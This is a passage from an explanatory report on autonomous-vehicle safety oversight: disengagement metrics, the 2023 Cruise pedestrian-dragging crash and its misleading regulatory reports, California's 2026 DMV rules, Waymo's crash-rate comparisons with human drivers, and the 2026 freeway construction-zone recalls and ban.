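| Suburban miles | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Dangerous mistakes downtown | 40 | 10 |
| Dangerous mistakes in the suburbs | 1 | 9 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 164 | 0 |
| Total disengagements reported | 205 | 19 |
| Miles per disengagement | 488 | 5,263 |

Birch looks almost 11 times better than Alder, although its car is twice as dangerous on any given street. If both companies had to use Birch's strict definition, Alder would report 41 disengagements to Birch's 19, and Birch would still look twice as good because of where its car drove.

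Birch's instruction to wait is the most worrying part of the example. A company that wants a good score has a reason to discourage its safety drivers from intervening, even though early intervention protects the public during a test. Ward's review cites no study that found a company doing this, but it does cite one that attributed 80% of disengagements to the test drivers, who often took over because they were uncomfortable or as a precaution. Those are the takeovers a company could most easily reduce without improving its software.

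### The crash at Fifth and Market

Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it operate commercially around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The only formal sanctions the DMV could impose were suspending or revoking a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet.

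At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next using two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

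The woman crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Within a second of the impact, it was no longer tracking her steadily.

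The Nissan knocked her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which reached her 0.78 seconds later. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as she entered the lane. It sent a braking command half a second after that and hit her at 18.6 mph. (In its public summary, Cruise nevertheless wrote that its car had "unavoidably struck her".) The front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

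About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, with her legs in view of one of its cameras. It stopped because it detected a spinning wheel. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

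After a crash, driverless cars are usually designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. Getting out of traffic often makes sense, but Koopman objects that the car may not know what it has just hit. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is until a remote worker confirms that it can move. A safety driver could also have prevented the dragging.

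Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the software to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact. The first collision was unusual, but the remedy does not depend on tracking her, because the car only had to detect that it had probably hit someone. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car behaved as programmed in a situation its designers had not adequately considered.

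### What Cruise told the regulators

The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, describes the company's response that night. One contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Photographs and videos from the scene were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. Senior staff concentrated on news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. One executive wanted to begin the regulators' briefings with a four-second clip to "establish clear fault of human driver", but there is no evidence that anyone showed regulators the clip.

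By the time the briefings began on October 3, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video for officials without describing what it showed. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud to NHTSA or the DMV. According to Cruise's employees, San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the video and discussed the dragging with them. Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and Cruise did not correct the story after its leaders knew about the dragging.

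The DMV gave a harsher account, saying that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video Cruise had played for the DMV. Its lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. They concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, so its finding on intent deserves some caution, though the rest of the report is unflattering to them.

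The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to dispute. NHTSA required a report within one day describing events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of another one ten days after the crash. It disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Yet NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the agency already had the full video before Cruise filed the first report, so the omission could hardly have hidden the dragging from it for long.

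Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. But a company may admit more in a settlement than prosecutors could have proved at trial, so the admission doesn't establish what individual employees intended.

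The Cruise case suggests that a reporting rule is easier to enforce when it requires specific information in writing. Investigators spent months on the case but could not establish what Cruise had shown the DMV on a video call. But NHTSA had asked for specific details in writing, so prosecutors could point to what Cruise had left out.

### The suspension and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its reasons included the missing information and, as Newsday reported, the danger the cars posed to the public. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. The company dismissed or lost many of its leaders, including the chief executive, and cut its workforce by 24%.

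The fines were small compared with the suspension. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The criminal settlement included a three-year agreement that required a compliance program and annual reports to prosecutors. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and it kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. The suspension may not have been GM's only reason, but it had taken away Cruise's main market.

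The suspension also helped make the details of the crash public. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV's order, and in January 2024 a judge at the Public Utilities Commission directed Cruise to file the firm's report. Cruise released the report that month, partly redacted, with Exponent's analysis attached, and Koopman's reconstruction is based on those documents. They gave outsiders a detailed explanation of why the car had dragged the woman, which the routine reports had not provided, but only after a regulator had stopped the company's business.

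### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted its largest revision of the rules since 2018. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of self-driving cars must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. Self-driving heavy trucks, which California had previously banned, must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

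Testing over these distances will catch common faults. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, a company that drives 50,000 miles has a 95% chance of encountering any fault that occurs at least once every 16,700 miles. But by its own count, Cruise drove more than five million miles before the first injury to a pedestrian. A failure that rare would have about a 2% chance of appearing in 100,000 miles.

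Besides mileage, the new application requires a company to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the road. The safety case has to cover at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV will evaluate it and may bring in outside experts, which is close to what federal investigators asked Arizona to do after Herzberg's death. One weakness is that the company has to describe its evidence but doesn't have to hand all of it over. The DMV can refuse or revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

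Several other changes respond to trouble on San Francisco's streets. In 2023 the city's fire department complained that driverless cars had interfered with its crews dozens of times, as Zhou (2026) recounts in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The legislature responded in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777, which the DMV's new rules put into effect.

Electronic orders to clear an area most directly address the firefighters' complaints. An emergency official can now send a company a message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and stay away. Previously, a crew at a fire had to deal with each car as it arrived.

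Companies must also staff an emergency telephone line and answer it within 30 seconds. San Francisco's blackout of December 20, 2025 showed how badly a company could perform without such a line. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. The legislature had required the telephone line the year before, so the blackout did not prompt the requirement.

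Citations address the older question of whom to ticket when a car with no driver runs a red light. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The Assembly's paper links this change to the general concerns of San Francisco's public safety officials, not to any single incident. The notice carries no set penalty. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury, but the police need not send the DMV a copy. The DMV could therefore have trouble detecting a missing notice. After the Cruise case, it seems unwise to require only the company to send these notices to the DMV.

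Koopman is less troubled by the lack of a fine. He told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that keeping a record of violations may be enough if it leads to consequences. The DMV can now impose more kinds of consequences, including cutting a company's fleet, hours or area, restricting driving in certain weather, and putting a human back in the car. In August 2023, it had to negotiate that kind of fleet reduction with Cruise.

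### What replaced the disengagement reports

The DMV abolished the disengagement reports. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it wrote that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and it accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were routine. Companies must now report four other kinds of event, along with their miles:

- **System failures:** malfunctions that lead a safety driver to take over.
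- **Immobilizations:** stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it away.
- **Hard braking during tests:** deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, cutting speed by at least 3 meters per second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.
- **Collisions:** crashes under any permit, in the federal format, even if the federal government abolishes its own requirement.

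This is better because reports on collisions, immobilizations and miles continue after deployment, when most of the driving takes place, and are more frequent than the old annual filing. A company also cannot redefine hard braking to improve its score, because the threshold is physical. The Assembly's paper links that measure to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and to a federal investigation of Cruise's sudden braking that ended with a recall.

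But some dangerous events could still go unreported. If a safety driver had been in the Cruise car at Fifth and Market and had braked in time, there would have been no collision to report. Hard braking would not have counted either, because the speed limit there was 25 mph. And since Exponent found no hardware or software failure, Cruise could have argued that there was no system failure to report. The old rule would have covered the takeover, however briefly Cruise described it. The new definition does include "degraded" performance, so it might also cover such a takeover if the DMV insists on a broad reading.

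The immobilization reports have a similar gap, because a car that stops for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not meet the definition. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips after the December blackout, so many of those 1,593 stops might not be reportable under the rules that followed. Any count is still an improvement, since until now the DMV had known about stalled cars only from social media and the news.

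## What Waymo's driverless miles show about safety

California dropped its disengagement reports because they revealed little about safety. By then Waymo had driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel for researchers to use a better measure, the rate of crashes that hurt people. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and in 2024 Waymo started a limited service in Austin. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, with no human driver in the car.

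### What the crash counts show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared Waymo with human drivers over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. They found that Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types they examined.

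Waymo has since completed two more studies, which the journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted after peer review, according to Awan (2026). Both address where and when the cars drive. The newer comparison covers 127 million miles and matches Waymo with human drivers in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. Waymo (2026) reports 359 fewer injury crashes than those drivers would have had, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

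Waymo also keeps a running tally on its website, using the method of the 2025 paper. It publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals are calculated by modeling Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare and independent events, and treating the human crash rate as exact. One crash can appear in more than one row.

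| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's safety gains vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against 72. Its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 against 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Usually the other driver seems to be the one who fails to stop, which better software in the Waymo can only partly prevent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended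 other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

Calculating all these rates requires mileage, which other companies do not publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, their share of driverless crashes was less than half their share of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Comparing crash types cannot show that driverless cars crash less overall, and at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample were Waymo's, but the pattern is consistent with the rates.

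### How the human benchmark works

Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the federal government, so the human crash rate used for comparison with Waymo's has to be estimated. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use and excludes freeways. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that federal law requires it to file, regardless of fault.

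The next step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

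Waymo then adjusts for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, and a taxi fleet spends much of its time there, so the company divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues developed this method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* because earlier comparisons matched locations only by county. The website's tally still doesn't adjust for time of day, because its mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a new source of mileage data to fill that gap. Human drivers crash more per mile at night, so a benchmark without this adjustment probably understates the relative safety of a fleet that often drives late.

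Unreported crashes are the hardest part of comparing Waymo with human drivers. The federal government estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo must report any alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which there is no good estimate of underreporting and fewer crashes presumably go unreported. Without the correction, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

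Teoh and colleagues attacked the same mismatch from the other end. They left the human figures alone and removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The calculation is short:

- **Waymo's rate:** 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.
- **Human rate:** 4.06 per million miles in the same areas and years, as given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).
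- **Rate ratio:** 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, which is a reduction of 68%.

Waymo's 64 crashes are few enough that chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The human crash rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on 222 billion miles. For crashes with injuries, IIHS reports a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although one method raises the human crash count and the other lowers Waymo's.

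### Why serious injuries come before deaths

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would be only modest evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers, since a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths and about a 21% chance of causing no more than one.

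On these figures, crashes with a serious injury or a death are nearly 20 times as common as deaths. Human drivers would have had 58 such crashes and Waymo had three, a difference too large to plausibly be luck.

Deaths may have fallen by a similar proportion, because Waymo's cars don't drink, speed or look at phones, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, with its software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. But a simulation can include only the mistakes that human drivers made in those crashes. Driverless cars can make new kinds of mistakes, as when a Cruise car misjudged what it had just hit, and nobody knows yet how many deaths such failures will cause per hundred million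 miles.

### What insurers paid for

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on whether anyone called the police. People file third-party liability claims to seek compensation from the insurer of the vehicle they blame, so these claims also partly reflect fault, which crash counts ignore. The reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims involving Waymo with those against human drivers in matching zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, it found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

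*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results of a second Swiss Re study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo's property claims were 88% lower and its injury claims 92% lower than those of human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, they were still 86% and 90% lower. The second comparison is more useful because it shows that Waymo's advantage is not merely from having new cars. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on these studies, so they are not independent, but it has a financial reason to be accurate because insurers lose money when they underestimate claims.

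### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to these studies is that Waymo's employees wrote most of them, chose the outcomes and built the benchmark. The company can point to peer review and to its data downloads, which identify each crash by its federal report number so that anyone can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues reached a similar answer with a different method, but they relied on Waymo for its mileage and judged the severity of crashes from narratives that companies had written.

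Jang's work gives some reason to worry about relying on the companies' narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' descriptions recognized only seven of these, apparently because it adopted the companies' framing. It also judged 18% of the crashes with a deployed airbag too minor to report, since the text never mentioned the airbag. Human readers may do better, but omissions like these could have lowered Teoh and colleagues' count. Even if the true number of reportable crashes were twice as high, 128 instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

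Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and a city might reasonably expect a professional service to beat a sober, attentive driver. Waymo answers that its cars replace the average driver, and that a crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It gives a similar reason for not using taxi and ride-hail drivers as the benchmark. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's streets, but not for judging whether Waymo is as safe as it should be. The company says that its crash tally cannot settle what counts as safe enough.

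Waymo's injury figures also look better because some of its cars are empty when they crash. A Waymo on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with a passenger. This difference explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Adjusting Waymo's tally roughly for this would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to a little over 70%.

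Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell just as much. This is good evidence that the benefit is not entirely an illusion, but it doesn't account for the extra miles Waymo's cars drive empty to pick up passengers, which private cars don't drive. Even so, at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

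Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, points out in an article mirrored at thevergetoday.pages.dev that Waymo's total mileage was about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This small share hardly affects the statistical precision, which depends on how many crashes the sample contains, but it matters for where the results apply. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow. Its driverless cars also did not use freeways during Teoh and colleagues' study period, and the researchers excluded freeways from the human comparison data, as Auto Service World notes. The company's own tally covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeway driving that later got Waymo into trouble in California.

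Crash rates leave out some harms. If a fire engine had been stuck behind one of the cars that stalled in San Francisco's blackout, the delay would not have added to the crash rate, even if someone had died in the fire. Waymo says that its figures include the danger from cars that stop unexpectedly in the road. The figures do include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo, but they exclude those in which a driver swerves around it without touching it and hits someone else. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is fair for the crashes it covers. But it is rare for hundreds of human drivers to stall on the same evening. Measuring the harm from such stalls takes a separate record, such as the immobilization reports that California now requires.

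### Which rules the miles came under

Waymo has the best safety record in the industry, and it drove 55% of its miles in California, the state with the most demanding permits. It drove another 34% in Arizona, 8% in Texas and 3% in Georgia. California's strict rules evidently did not stop Waymo from gathering evidence on a large scale.

California's rules may have delayed driverless service there. The public could ride in driverless cars in Phoenix two years before they could in San Francisco, and whatever Waymo's engineers learned in Arizona during those years went into the cars that California later approved. An advocate of light rules could fairly credit Arizona's approach with that early learning. But Phoenix was also an easier place to start. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile on the San Francisco streets where it operates as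 on those in Phoenix, so a cautious company might have started in Arizona even if both states had had the same law.

The results by city don't allow a straightforward comparison of the regimes, because they put Waymo's rates for injury crashes next to IIHS's figures for crashes serious enough to report to the police.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (Waymo) | Reduction (IIHS) |
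|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's column and the worst result in IIHS's, apart from Austin, where the sample is small and early. Supporters of California's rules could cite the 90%, and supporters of Arizona's could cite the 76%, but the two columns aren't directly comparable. Waymo's covers only crashes with injuries and runs to June 2026, while IIHS's includes crashes that only damaged property and stops at 2024. Streetsblog USA cautions that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Waymo's 90% depends on a human benchmark that is the highest of the five.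 If that benchmark were half as high, the reduction would be 80%, still large but smaller than those in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's crash rates range from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, varying much less than the benchmarks. The rates in the two Californian cities, which have identical state rules, differ by more than those in San Francisco and Phoenix. Austin, where Waymo arrived before Texas required permits, has the lowest rate. But that rate is based on about 11 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.93, a range that includes the rates of all the other cities. The cars use one company's technology everywhere, so we would expect similar rates whatever the local law.

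The crash counts come from the federal reporting order, the benchmark depends on decades of police records, and Waymo volunteered the mileage, so little of this evidence became public because of state testing rules. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi developer, but without those companies' mileage, they could not tell whether the counts were good or bad. Voluntary disclosure is biased, because a company with a high crash rate gains nothing by publishing the mileage that would reveal it.

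California did better for a time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, used mileage from filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles to compare Waymo, Cruise and human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless record there covered only about three-quarters of a million miles, too few to judge serious injuries, but outsiders could still calculate a crash rate for a company that had not chosen to publicize one.

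### Showing safety and sharing how to achieve it

Waymo's figures show that a particular system is safe, which is useful to a passenger, an insurer or a city deciding whether to let the fleet grow. But another developer can't learn from them how to build a safe car. The figures show that it is possible to cut injury crashes at intersections by 96%, but not what the software predicts, how long it waits or how it responds to a driver who seems about to run a red light.

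The tally also doesn't show which improvements worked, because it combines all of Waymo's software and hardware versions. Waymo combines them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. It decides whether a new version is ready using an internal safety framework and safety case, which include simulations, tests and acceptance criteria. Waymo describes this process publicly and has commissioned outside reviews of parts of it. The crash record provides a later check on whether the process worked.

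An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues, which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The reduction is now 82%. That benchmark has since changed and the fleet has moved into new cities, so the steady percentage may hide real improvement. But most of the advantage over human drivers was there early, and much of what the public gained from the next 264 million miles was certainty about it, especially for serious injuries.

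Waymo does share its measurement methods. Its researchers published their benchmarks in advance, and a checklist of good practice for such comparisons is on its way to becoming an international standard. Any competitor could use these tools to show that its cars are safe, if it were willing to publish its mileage. The federal investigation of Uber's crash in Tempe was more useful for learning how to make cars safe than all of Waymo's totals, because it traced the collision to specific software faults.

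## Waymo's construction-zone failures and the California freeway ban

Waymo's published crash figures leave out freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026. The company's recall filings cover 24 such incidents between April and November. Waymo changed its software or operations three times to prevent them, but they happened again each time.

### Thirteen incursions on three days

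Waymo opened freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to Hoodline (2025), it had first tested the rides with employees for months, as well as on closed courses and in extensive simulation. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving was "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as a backup.

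Companies notify NHTSA of a defect by filing a Part 573 report. The earliest incursion in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened on April 11, about five months after the launch, when a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more followed there on April 19. The next day, an internal safety committee began reviewing the incursions. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had taken steps to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

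On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. That night a passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote that his Waymo had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. SFist (2026) reports that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over before this began, so the software may not have been solely responsible. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and soon announced it was pausing freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

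All 13 incursions happened on three days. Waymo's cars share their software, so a closure that confuses one may well confuse the next. When a human driver misreads a row of cones and endangers the workers behind it, the next driver will probably read the cones correctly.

### The June recall

On June 8, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank, but described two problems. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect the cones but drive between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo did not identify the other hazards in the filing or report how many of the incursions each problem caused.

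Waymo described the remedy in an amended report on July 2. The new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. When a car detected that it might be inside one, it would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures in advance and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

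Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and finished updating the fleet on June 29. The federal regulator, NHTSA, had little part in judging whether the fix worked. Its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), summarizes the promised remedy but sets no test for it. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) did not report the return to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles until July 30, so the cars may have driven on freeways for about a month before most passengers could ride in them there.

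### Why the remedy did not hold

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a new recall filing in which Waymo describes another update on November 6, meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three Waymo cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

| What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|
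| From April 20: restricted freeway driving, then improved the response to closures | May 18: seven cars entered closed lanes |
| June 16 to 29: updated the software across the fleet | October 1 to November 6: eight more incidents |
| November 6: updated the software again | November 9: three cars entered closed lanes |

Waymo had not announced a final remedy by the end of November, and the reported parts of the new filing do not explain why the June fix failed. The filing describes the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a problem close to the original defect.

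The June remedy likely had a weakness. Two of its protections, slowing down and responding better to emergency vehicles, worked only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. But failing to recognize construction zones was half of the original problem, and a car that failed to do so would get neither protection. Advance information about planned closures could compensate, but only where the information was complete and the road crew kept to the plan.

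The quiet summer was also limited evidence that the remedy worked. Before the recall, Waymo had three days with incursions in roughly half a year of freeway service, or about one every nine weeks. It then went 14 weeks, from June 25 to October 1, without an incident that appears in its filings. If the remedy had done nothing, the chance of a gap that long would still have been e^(−14/9), or about 21%. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same amount of freeway driving and road work in both periods. If Waymo returned to the freeways gradually, the gap is even weaker evidence.

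### The traffic break and the DMV's order

California's DMV cited two incidents when it finally intervened. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

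The traffic break exposed a gap in the June remedy. Waymo had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles when the cars detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on any stretch of open freeway. The remedy addressed the situation in which the failure first appeared, but not the general problem that the cars did not reliably respect temporary closures.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Route 101 incident to November 5 and the traffic break to November 6. Waymo's filing dates a three-car incursion to November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, places the Route 101 incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better than November 5. Potter and Waymo may be describing the same event. If so, the DMV acted within two days of that event, after Waymo's latest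 update had failed.

The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It barred driverless freeway operation as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

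The order is much narrower than the suspension that ended Cruise's driverless service in 2023. Waymo still carries passengers on surface streets, and Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV has therefore removed most of the danger while letting Waymo keep working on the problem.

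To get the order lifted, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). In June, Waymo itself had decided when its cars were ready to return. The DMV has not announced a timeline, and the conditions it has described do not include a required mileage or passing score.

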